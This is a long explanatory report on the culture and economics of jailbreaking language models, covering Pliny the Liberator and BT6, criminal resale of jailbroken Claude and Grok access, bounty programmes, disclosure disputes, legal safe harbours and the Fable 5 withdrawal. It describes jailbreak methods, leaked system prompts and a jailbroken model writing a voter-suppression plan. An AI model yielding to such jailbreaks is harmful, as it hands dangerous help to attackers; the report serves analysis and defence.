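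Pliny gained peers and recognition by posting in public, much as hackers on the old bulletin boards had by passing quizzes and uploading files. The first members of BASI were Twitter friends who had seen Pliny's early posts. By 2024 Pliny was doing paid contract work that included red teaming, and said that AI companies had contacted Pliny and were "quite impressed". Followers also came to expect Pliny to perform, and when Anthropic opened a public jailbreaking challenge, people on Twitter called on Pliny to try it.

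### Pliny's case against guardrails

Pliny told VentureBeat that they jailbroke models partly out of temperament: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over companies with far more money and researchers. Pliny also wanted to show people what the models could really do, and to make them available for jokes, songs and medical or financial analysis. They thought, too, that removing a model's "chains" might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. The phreaks had plenty of grievances against AT&T, but they had no similar worry about the telephone network itself.

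In *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview with Pliny and a colleague who uses the name John V., Pliny gave more weight to principle. Pliny called jailbreaking "central" to everything else they did and said it was about freedom of information and freedom of speech. In Pliny's view, people and AI models will come to depend on each other so closely that restrictions on the models will restrict human minds too. This position is close to the principle in Levy's hacker ethic that all information should be free, and it goes further than that of the DAN makers, who accepted some filters.

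Pliny argues on practical grounds that guardrails don't work. In Pliny's view, defenders are "fighting against infinity" because every new feature gives attackers more to try, and an experienced attacker refused by one model will switch to another. Pliny also argues that the added layers make the model less capable and less creative. As evidence, Pliny said that companies that care less about guardrails seem to get better benchmark results from models of the same size, but gave no figures. The podcast's description calls guardrails "security theater", meaning measures that look protective without protecting anyone.

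Some of Pliny's statements suggest that guardrails do slow attackers down. In 2024 they said the hardest models to jailbreak were those that limited user input or had filters strict enough to wipe the whole conversation. They also told VentureBeat that no company had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks, though VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt. Both could be true, because Pliny said a prompt that had stopped working usually needed only a few retries or a couple of changed words. Reddit users had kept DAN working in the same way. But developers have added defences since 2024, and a couple of changed words may no longer be enough.

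Pliny does want some protections, but would rather fix the system around a model than train the model to refuse, for example by making sure an AI agent that knows a customer's credit card number cannot leak it. This is sensible advice for preventing leaks, but it helps less when somebody asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, because the answer itself is dangerous and there may be no surrounding system to fix. Pliny thinks safety work of this kind belongs in "meatspace", the physical world, but did not explain on the podcast what it would involve.

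### BASI and BT6

BASI began as a handful of friends who made red-teaming games for one another. By December 2025, according to John V, it had close to 40,000 members. It is unclear how many of them were active jailbreakers, and John V gave no number when a host asked how many were just reading. Most of the accounts that Shen and colleagues studied in 2023 had shared only one jailbreak.

The BASI server runs competitions with small prizes, and some members have thanked Pliny for a place where they learned to jailbreak. John V also said that several AI security start-ups copy material from the server to build their products. If so, BASI's members are doing unpaid research for these companies, as ChatGPT's first jailbreakers did for OpenAI.

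Anyone can join BASI, but BT6, the collective that Pliny leads, selects its members. Latent Space describes it as two cohorts totaling 28 "operators" vetted for skill and integrity. The bulletin boards Meyer studied were similarly split between beginners and an elite. John V compared Pliny to King Arthur and the other operators to the knights of the round table. BT6 presents itself as a white-hat group, meaning it tests systems with permission. Its contracts cover both a model and whatever a company has connected to it, such as email or a web browser.

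At least one BT6 operator had worked for Pangea, a security company that CrowdStrike bought, and others have ties to Dreadnode, which builds AI tools for attacking systems. So by 2025 some prominent jailbreakers had close links with the computer security industry. Those links don't show that jailbreaking began there, because Pliny was already famous by then and BT6 may have recruited professionals for their experience.

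BT6 says it stands for "radical transparency". According to Latent Space, the group has a strict rule of turning down any job whose data it cannot publish. But John V said in the interview that BT6 would accept a company's demand for secrecy if refusing meant never touching its newest technology. "We're open source up until we can't be," he said. People who enjoy breaking technology place a high value on access to it before release, and the companies control that access.

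Pliny has sometimes put openness ahead of money. They did not compete for the cash bounty in Anthropic's challenge because the company would not release the data it had collected. They lent their name to part of a contest run by HackAPrompt, a red-teaming platform, on condition that the organisers publish the data, and HackAPrompt has published every submission. On the podcast, Pliny said that people had put "a lot of temptation" in front of them and that getting wealthy was never the goal, though donations and grants were welcome. Outsiders can't check how much Pliny has turned down. Fame also makes it easier to get contracts, so someone who gives prompts away may still earn money indirectly.

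### What a screenshot can prove

Some security professionals think Pliny's reputation is undeserved. Daily News' *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits* summarises a complaint by someone who claims to work on guardrails at one of the largest cloud computing companies. The critic called the exploits "slop" that relied on basic, outdated techniques and often produced invented code or facts that anyone could find with a search engine. The critic also feared that sensational posts would frighten politicians into restricting openly released models, which Pliny wants to protect.

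An old technique can still work, as blue boxes did for years, so the complaint about old techniques is weak. Blocking a prompt after it has been posted doesn't show that the jailbreak failed, even if safety teams can do it as easily as the critic says. A much better question is whether the answers were accurate and told people anything new, and the prosecution of Neidorf collapsed over a similar question.

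Developers have responded to some public jailbreak claims by saying that the output was harmless or that a different model wrote it. A screenshot usually can't settle either point. Anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking a screenshot, and a genuine screenshot may leave out earlier messages or failed attempts. Some services also pass certain requests to another model, so the model named on screen may not be the one that answered.

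Language models can write a confident, detailed recipe that would not work, and most readers neither know how to test it nor want to. A careful poster who blacks out the dangerous lines also removes what an expert would need to check the answer. Even a genuine recording can mislead, as when a bug in Anthropic's challenge let Pliny reach the final screen by resubmitting an old answer.

To make a claim that others could check, a jailbreaker would have to record the exact model, the date, the settings and the whole conversation. A tester would then run the prompt on a list of requests chosen in advance, say ten times for each of six requests, and count the successes. The tester would also make the same requests without the jailbreak, since the model might answer them anyway. An expert would judge whether the answers were correct and whether they went beyond what is easy to find. Somebody claiming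 a universal jailbreak would need to test it on many different kinds of request.

None of this requires publishing the prompt, because the finder can give it to a tester in confidence. The cryptographic hash that Miller recommended would help establish who found the prompt first, but not whether it works. Pliny has often taken the simpler course of posting the prompt, which is much better evidence than a picture because anyone can try it, but also makes the jailbreak available to everyone. These questions became more pressing in June 2026, when Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5.

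### A specialist under a real name

Valen Tagliabue trained in psychology, took up red teaming in 2023 and won HackAPrompt's first competition. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes what the competition revealed about language models and lists Tagliabue as an author. Contest results and research papers give a jailbreaker credit without a pseudonym or a post on release day. They are also easier to trust than a screenshot, because someone other than the jailbreaker judges the results.

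HackAPrompt now uses Tagliabue's profile to promote red teaming as "the next big career". But it has an interest in recruiting people, and a contest winner isn't a typical entrant. The work can also be emotionally hard, as Tagliabue told the journalist Jamie Bartlett in *The Guardian* in April 2026. People who jailbreak for a living can't stop as easily as hobbyists can when it is no longer fun.

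Neither Pliny nor Tagliabue had a background in breaking into computers when they started jailbreaking. Pliny told Latent Space that writing jailbreaks was "99% intuition" and that technical knowledge helped only a little. The jailbreaker tries to understand how a model will react and to form a kind of bond with it, and a psychology degree might be better preparation for that than programming. Pliny added that technical knowledge matters more for testing the security of a whole system.

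### Selling jailbroken access

On 13 March 2026 a new user called Trim introduced himself on a Russian-language crime forum and posted a free guide to getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, an analysis for the security company Cato Networks, reports that Trim gave names to six techniques and said his income depended on them. Trim told the forum that he was not selling anything and wanted to earn its trust by being useful. Another member confirmed in a detailed reply that the methods worked.

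Like Pliny, Trim had given away techniques under a handle to build a reputation, and he soon tried to make money from it. On 21 June he announced AI Pentest Checker, a program that searches websites for security flaws. It combined 14 existing scanning tools with Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5, and Trim said its instructions to Claude came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes him as selling the program. The June post offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for business partners, which shows that he intended to sell the program but not that anyone had paid for it.

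Maor considers the leaked system prompt enormously significant because it would tell attackers exactly which rules they had to get around. It may help them, but the model's training and classifiers would still apply, and only Trim vouched for where the prompt came from.

Trim's guide gives some support to Pliny's claim that attackers just switch models. He recommended several alternatives for when Claude refused, including a model with its restrictions removed that readers could run on a rented server. So Claude's safeguards stopped some requests, but attackers could try them on other models. Three months later, though, Trim built his program around Claude. If the unrestricted models had been just as good for his purposes, he would have had little reason to keep working around Anthropic's safeguards.

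Kriminal, a website that sells answers from an AI with "no filters, no guardrails", keeps its methods secret. It charges $12.99 to $99 a month, or ten cents a message, and takes payment in cryptocurrency. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that Kriminal was a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model, although it had advertised on a crime network that it was not. ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. The code named Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the main model and listed Claude and others for particular tasks. Kriminal added a jailbreak prompt to each customer's request and sold the answer as its own.

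ThreatDown also asked the service which model it was using. The reply was Grok 4, but the code listed versions of Grok 3. Both models come from the same company, but the mismatch in versions is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's description of itself. ThreatDown treated the reply as suggestive and based its conclusion on the code.

Kriminal sells answers but keeps its prompt secret, because a buyer could reuse the prompt or pass it on. Game crackers also hid their techniques, but they signed their work. Kriminal's operators hide behind a brand and want customers to believe that there is no jailbreak. They can easily replace a brand that attracts police attention, whereas Pliny would lose years of reputation by changing names.

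Judging by its own figures, Kriminal seems to be a small business, although ThreatDown calls it one of the most popular tools of its kind. The site claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If those are totals, the average user had sent about eight messages, and at ten cents each, the messages would have brought in about $1,840.

Other companies that monitor online crime describe a market with many similar services. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the market had settled on selling jailbroken access to commercial models, despite many claims of independent criminal models. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* (2025) describes an earlier Grok-based service that an account named keanu advertised that February. Sellers also compete to be first. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak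 Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking user claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt a day after the model's release.

Such claims deserve even less trust than a hobbyist's screenshot, because the seller wants the reader's money. Rapid7 (2026) found that many of these services are short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names. According to Cisco Talos, many criminals jailbreak ordinary commercial models themselves, partly because sellers commit fraud and partly because models without restrictions take a lot of computing power to run. Unrestricted models are easy to find, however. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) cites a count of 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers labelled them uncensored or something similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million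 times in 30 days, though one person can account for many downloads, and plenty of users want an uncensored model for reasons unrelated to crime.

Kriminal is hard to shut down because each of its suppliers sees only part of the business. The payment company doesn't know what customers are buying, and the hosting company sees only traffic. Grok's rules forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its answers, so its developer, now called SpaceXAI, has clear grounds to close the accounts behind the service. When SiliconANGLE published its report on 19 August 2026, SpaceXAI had not said publicly whether it had closed them.

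## Contests, bounties and legal protection offered to jailbreakers

Since 2023, AI developers and independent organisers have invited people to jailbreak language models in public contests and bounty programmes. Most of these events depend on a developer to supply the model, set the task or pay the winners, whereas demo makers ran competitions without help from software companies. Entrants get permission to attack the model, which the DAN makers never had, but may have to keep their findings secret.

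| Programme | Who could enter | Top reward or prize fund | Prompts made public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Anyone online | About $35,000 in total | Yes |
| DEF CON exercise, 2023 | Anyone at the conference | Graphics cards | Yes, the next year |
| Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty, 2024 | Invited testers | $15,000 | No |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Anyone online | $20,000 | No |
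| Anthropic's second bounty, May 2025 | Invited testers | $25,000 | No |
| HackAPrompt's sequel, 2025 | Anyone online | About $100,000 in total | Yes, for Pliny's part |
| OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025 | Vetted applicants | $25,000 | No |

### Open contests

The first HackAPrompt, which Tagliabue won, ran online in May and June 2023. More than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts. At each level, players had to make a model ignore its instructions and print "I have been PWNED", the same hacker slang that Pliny uses. Like the demoscene's size limits, this goal was difficult but harmless, so the organisers could publish the whole collection without publishing any dangerous answers. However, getting a model to print that sentence doesn't show that it would explain how to make a weapon.

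Gandalf, a free online game from the AI security company Lakera, also has a harmless target. Players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Pliny, a famous jailbreaker, told Latent Space that they and many other prompt writers had trained on it. Some teenagers in the 1980s had similarly started on the easier bulletin boards.

The largest in-person exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas where the Cult of the Dead Cow had released Back Orifice 25 years earlier. The White House supported it, and eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, supplied models. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop and didn't know whose model they were attacking. They could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a false claim about a real person. The 2,244 participants held more than 17,000 conversations.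 Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped to organise the exercise, published a report and the data in 2024.

An hour with an unfamiliar model is a reasonable test of what an ordinary user might find by accident, but a poor test of how well the model would resist someone who kept trying for a week. Participants also earned points for completed tasks, which encouraged them to do the easy ones first.

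OpenAI was a sponsor of HackAPrompt's 2025 sequel, which included questions about chemical and biological weapons and the separate set of challenges named after Pliny. When one of the podcast's hosts asked about relations with HackAPrompt, Pliny joked that the two were enemies, like the Crips and the Bloods, then explained that they had worked together.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Developers' own bounties concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because someone trying to make a weapon would have many questions, and a jailbreak that worked for only one would be of little use. Anthropic's first programme, announced in August 2024, gave testers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the full reward, a tester had to get detailed answers to all ten with one technique.

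The testers were attacking Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of what Claude may and may not discuss. Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past the classifiers, and nobody got answers to more than five of the ten questions. Alex Robey, a researcher who has developed his own defence, told the publication that tests on this scale were rare.

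The version of the classifiers that jailbreakers attacked was not fit for public use, because it took too much computing to run and refused too many harmless questions. Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Anthropic reports that this version increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

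In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack this version for a week. The challenge had eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and 339 people took part. Four of them got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The invited testers had no such success in two months, but they faced a more restrictive system and two more questions, so the results don't show which group was better.

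Anthropic (2025) opened another private bounty through HackerOne that May, for a newer, unreleased version. It said that limiting the number of participants would let its staff reply to submissions promptly. Applicants had to be experienced red teamers or to have shown that they could find jailbreaks in language models. Publishing jailbreaks is an obvious way to show this, so the programme may have rewarded people for publishing their earlier findings even though it kept its own private. It closed after a few days, on 18 May, and its testers moved to a successor programme for the new Claude Opus 4.

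Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. This may be useful to Anthropic, but it lets people turn in jailbreaks that someone else found, and jailbreakers care a great deal about credit.

OpenAI ran similar bounties in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser, and then for GPT-5. The company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did this with several prompts. Miller had complained that someone selling a flaw could hardly describe it to a buyer without giving it away. This problem did not arise here because OpenAI set the price in advance and owned the models. However, participants had to sign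 a nondisclosure agreement that barred them from sharing their prompts, the model's answers or anything they found.

By January 2026 Anthropic had a more efficient system that added about 1% to the computation required. In the 1,700-hour test, testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest rate it has measured. However, the rate depends heavily on who was trying, because a thousand hopeless attempts would lower it without making the system safer.

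The number of hours spent attacking a system is a doubtful measure of its security for the same reason. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a different developer's model, in six hours. According to CNAS (2026), a new automated technique has made jailbreaks easier to discover. If specialists can automate much of the search, a contest in which hundreds of people write prompts by hand may not show how well a system would withstand a well-equipped attacker.

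Mozilla, whose browser bounty had helped raise the price of bugs, started a jailbreak bounty called 0DIN in 2024. Unlike the developers' programmes, 0DIN buys jailbreaks for many companies' models, which gives it a catalogue of techniques to try on each new release. It found that 130 of these techniques worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8. In a brief test before Fable 5 became unavailable, it found 11 that worked on that model. 0DIN expected the Fable 5 count to rise with more testing, so the fall from 130 to 91 is the more reliable sign of progress.

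### Pliny and the data from Anthropic's challenge

Anthropic offered no prize money when it opened the February 2025 challenge. Pliny entered with a modified version of a prompt that had worked on an older Claude model, although Anthropic had trained its models heavily against the original prompt. Pliny recalled getting through about four of the eight levels before a bug let them reach the end by submitting the same answer repeatedly. Pliny posted a recording and explained what had happened.

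Anthropic replied that it had fixed the bug, that its servers showed no winner yet and that people were welcome to keep trying. The fix had sent Pliny back to the first level, and Pliny asked what they would gain by starting again and whether the company would release the data it was "farming from the community for free". Anthropic then added rewards of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for doing it with a universal jailbreak. It did not release the data, and Pliny chose not to compete for the rewards.

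They also disagreed about what would count as winning. Jan Leike, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, wanted a single jailbreak that worked on all eight levels. One of the podcast's hosts thought this looked like changing the rules partway through. Pliny found the idea of "one jailbreak" unclear, since the wording changed with each question and the attack took several messages. Anthropic had already required a single technique that worked on every question in its private bounty, so it didn't invent the rule to deny Pliny a win. But a jailbreaker who had missed the earlier programme could easily have assumed that reaching the last level was enough. Pliny also said that the AI system judging the answers wrongly accepted some and wrongly rejected others, and compared the experience to playing skee-ball with a broken sensor.

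The argument about data is more important than the argument about the bug. Pliny thinks people who do the work should at least be able to see the results. Pliny also argues that no company has enough researchers to explore everything a model might do, so testers would find more if they could build on one another's discoveries. A small developer that can't afford a bounty could use a public collection of the results, much as start-ups, by John V's account, already use the BASI server. Independent researchers could use it to check the company's claims about its defences.

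Attackers would have the same access. Mascellino's report of the program Trim built on jailbroken Claude models is good evidence that working techniques are useful to criminals. The danger is greater with data from Anthropic's challenge, because a successful conversation would contain answers about chemical weapons. The company could publish only the prompts, but anyone could use a working prompt to get the answers again.

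Culp wanted finders to wait for a patch before publishing, and Pliny is also willing to wait. On the podcast, they said that companies could release the data after a delay and keep it from a "direct enemy". This position is more moderate than BT6's slogan of radical transparency suggests.

It is hard to decide when a delay in publication should end. Developers keep old models available after releasing better-protected ones. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Dubach (2026) notes that Anthropic will not retire it before 5 February 2027. Publishing a jailbreak that no longer works on the newest model could still help someone attack an older one. 0DIN's results also show that many techniques still work after the model they were first used on has been replaced. A delay would be safer if it lasted until the technique had stopped working on every available model, but a developer could then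 postpone publication indefinitely by keeping an old model running.

Pliny's case is strongest for contests like HackAPrompt, where the target is harmless, and for conversations in which the model refused, and weakest for a working universal jailbreak that gets help with chemical weapons. Anthropic could, for instance, have published most of the failed attempts and shared the rest with vetted researchers. Paying people also partly answers the complaint that the company was getting free labour, but at most four of the 339 participants can have received any of the $55,000.

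### What a bounty does not pay for

In April 2023, a few weeks after Brockman wrote that OpenAI was considering a bounty, the company started one with rewards of up to $20,000. It paid for ordinary security flaws but not jailbreaks. OpenAI reasonably explained that problems with a model's behaviour were not individual bugs that it could fix directly, and asked people to report them through a separate form. The later biology bounties avoided this problem by paying only for techniques powerful enough to justify a broader repair.

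Most of what hobbyists do therefore earns nothing, because the companies offering $25,000 did not want to buy rude songs, insults or another version of DAN. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the company's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. Persuading a model to continue after it has declined in conversation did not qualify, because nearly all models have that weakness. This definition is much narrower than the usual one, and few of the prompts on Albert's website would have met it.

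A bounty limited to weapons also excludes other jailbreaks that could do serious harm. Two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that journalists at the publication *Transformer* had jailbroken Opus 4.6 in a long conversation. The model wrote an 11-page plan for discouraging people from voting in Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas. The plan called for 135 convincing fake TikTok personalities and 3,000 more accounts that would post up to 9,000 comments a day. It included sample posts, staffing requirements and an estimate of how likely the operation was to be caught. Nobody tested whether the plan would work, and carrying it out would still have cost millions of dollars.

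Tim Van hamme, a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, goes further. "Companies do not care about jailbreaking," he writes in *Jailbreaking*, adding that his group can't entirely disagree. He argues that attackers take the easiest route, which is seldom a clever prompt. They can download an open model whose refusals somebody has already removed, and then nobody can patch it or close their account. If they write prompts for a commercial model, they have to start again whenever the developer improves its defences. He also thought that a successful jailbreak gave people little that they couldn't find in textbooks, search engines or online communities.

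The undated essay cites a paper due to appear later in 2024, so it describes models much weaker than today's. Van hamme expected the risk to grow as companies let AI systems handle email, payments and software. His group sells help with AI security, so it has a reason to direct companies' attention towards the systems around a model. The $25,000 bounties show that developers care a great deal about a few kinds of jailbreak. Trim's choice of Claude is evidence against the idea that attackers simply switch to open models.

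Jailbreaking can also make a model's answers worse. When Anthropic tested models on difficult science questions, scores fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some jailbreaks. This supports the view that many jailbreaks are less dangerous than they look in a screenshot. But the drop varied with the technique, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

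### Unanswered reports

People who report a jailbreak outside a paid contest may get no reply. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a complaint from a researcher who had worked with CERT/CC staff on seven ways of jailbreaking language models. Claude was vulnerable to two of them. The researcher told Anthropic, which marked the reports as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November, the researcher retested one of the two techniques, called Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer the new reports.

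This is probably the jailbreak of the same name in CERT/CC's public warning *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025). Christopher Cullen, who wrote the warning, credited that technique to David Kuszmar and a second one to Jacob Liddle. He also recorded that various companies had changed their services to prevent the attacks. If the two accounts concern the same prompts, the prompts still worked on Claude about 19 months after the warning.

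The fix may never have covered every Claude model, or a later model may have lost the protection. Software companies guard against such losses by keeping a test for each flaw they fix and running it on every new version. An AI developer could do the same with reported jailbreaks. Blocking the exact wording would not stop a reworded attack, but it would prevent the embarrassment of a known prompt working again.

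Other finders have made similar complaints. clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarises AI news, reported that one researcher waited 94 days without a response from Anthropic's model bounty email address. The researcher received two standard replies from elsewhere in the company, but both treated the findings as feedback, not security flaws. Anthropic then released Opus 4.7, which the researcher said had the same weakness. According to PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude models show jailbreak vulnerabilities, exfiltrate data*, a different researcher contacted the company several times over 27 days, got no acknowledgement and published everything. Many people on Bugtraq had justified full disclosure on the same grounds.

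All three complaints come from the finders, and the last two reached the public through brief summaries that don't include Anthropic's account. An unanswered report may also have been wrong, a duplicate or outside the company's definition of a jailbreak. AI now writes so many reports that reviewers have less time for each one, as Stenberg and Google found. Still, a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone has read the report. A short reply explaining a rejection would cost much less than a bounty, and might persuade some people to keep a flaw private for longer.

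Developers do respond to some reports. Willison describes a group of academics who discovered how to read the hidden model reasoning that several companies had sent to users in encrypted form. All the companies acknowledged the report, and the attack then stopped working. The flaw was a specific mistake in how the companies used their encryption keys. It was much more like an ordinary software bug than most jailbreaks are, so it was probably easier for staff to recognise and repair. As academics writing a paper, the group may also have received more attention than a stranger with a handle would have.

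### Account bans and the law

The most likely penalty for jailbreaking outside an authorised programme is losing one's account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who uses its products, including through another company's service. In 2025 it prohibited bypassing Claude's guardrails to get harmful output without Anthropic's permission. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports in *Anthropic Usage Policy* that penalties range from slower service to suspension or a permanent ban. It also notes that the rules against sexual material involving children cover fiction and role-play, and that Anthropic has committed to reporting violations. Someone who tested those safeguards with a role-play jailbreak could therefore be in far more trouble than someone who tried to get vulgar lyrics, even if they meant well.

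Anthropic changed the policy in October 2026 to prohibit sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) reports that adversarial testing remains acceptable. In context, this seems to mean only that the company won't treat testing as cruelty, not that it gives general permission to jailbreak Claude.

Criminal prosecution is less likely. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they merely misuse information they are allowed to see. Someone who types an unusual prompt into their own ChatGPT account has a good argument that they never entered such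 an area. The argument is weaker if the prompt makes an AI agent open another person's files.

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. Neidorf and Riggs had no such protection, though Riggs probably wouldn't have qualified, because he copied BellSouth's document without permission. The policy covers testing for security flaws, and it is unclear whether a model has such a flaw if it gives racist answers or explains how to make a poison. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

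AI researchers also asked for an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to protect people who bypass a model's technical restrictions to study bias and other harmful behaviour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had already won an exemption for iPhone owners. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused the researchers' request on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office acknowledged that the research was valuable but found that the researchers' main difficulties came from companies closing their accounts and enforcing their terms of service, which an exemption from copyright law would not have prevented. Unlike iPhone owners, who keep their phones, researchers lose access to the model when a company closes their account.

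Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had addressed this difficulty a few months earlier in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test a system in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed normal rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one, in which it would promise not to close their accounts. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher's prompts from a criminal's, a university or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, and anyone who lost an account could appeal. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea.

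The proposal would help academics more than hobbyists. Pliny could not easily register with a university without revealing their identity, and a teenager on Reddit would have no institution to vouch for them. But somebody has to decide who counts as a good-faith tester, or Trim could claim the same protection. An appeals process might suit hobbyists better, because reviewers would judge them by what they had done with the account.

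A second paper by Longpre and another large group, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a central body that would pass each report to every developer whose models might be affected. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so without such a body, a finder may have to contact each company separately. CERT/CC did some of this work when it published the Inception warning, though the later complaint suggests that a central body also needs to check whether fixes last.

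Developers have adopted some of these protections. OpenAI extended its promise of legal protection to cover research on model safety after seeing a draft of the first paper. Anthropic promises not to sue people who report security flaws under its disclosure rules. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise that any company on its platform can adopt for AI testing. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action, waive terms of service that would prohibit the research, and support the researcher if someone else sues.

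HackerOne's wording covers more than the protection given to hackers who attacked the Pentagon's websites in 2016, because it includes tests for harmful answers that are not security breaches. Companies can choose whether to adopt it, and it applies only to systems they own or control. A person who jailbreaks a model through another company's app, as Kriminal's customers did with Grok, might need both companies to promise protection.

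## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak that took a model offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it on 12 June after an order from the US government. The government issued the order after learning privately that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 that week and posted results on X. Some accounts merge the two events, but Pliny's posts led to no official action.

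### The launch and Pliny's claim

Fable 5 came out alongside Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early sessions never triggered this switch, and that outside testers in a bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

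The UK AI Security Institute made more progress than the bounty result suggests. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its Fable 5 model card that the institute developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so the institute's method presumably worked only on a limited range of requests.

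Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who got slightly past the classifiers would then usually reach only this harmless material. Anthropic calls this precaution a safety margin. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained. On 10 June, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers had also accused the company of "secret sabotage" for limiting the model's abilities without telling them, and that Anthropic was backing down.

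That same day, Pliny announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, they said they had used several AI agents in the attack and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. They posted screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt.

Anthropic reviewed the examples and said that Fable 5 had not written some of them, and that the others contained only general information already available to the public. The first claim is plausible, because Opus 4.8 often answers sensitive questions in Fable 5's place. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Pliny's screenshots could not settle the dispute either. Pliny's prompts may have overcome some of the model's refusals without getting past its classifiers, which mattered more to Anthropic.

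### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) recounts the next two days, mostly from unnamed sources. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share a report by its researchers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. CNAS writes that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, but Axios reports only that the companies called. Anthropic understood that the government had received evidence of one possible jailbreak.

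Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its reasons for going to the government are not obvious. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. It is also unclear whether Amazon first gave Anthropic time to respond, as is standard in coordinated disclosure.

The two sides gave different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. The government may have both talked with Anthropic at length and given it an ultimatum.

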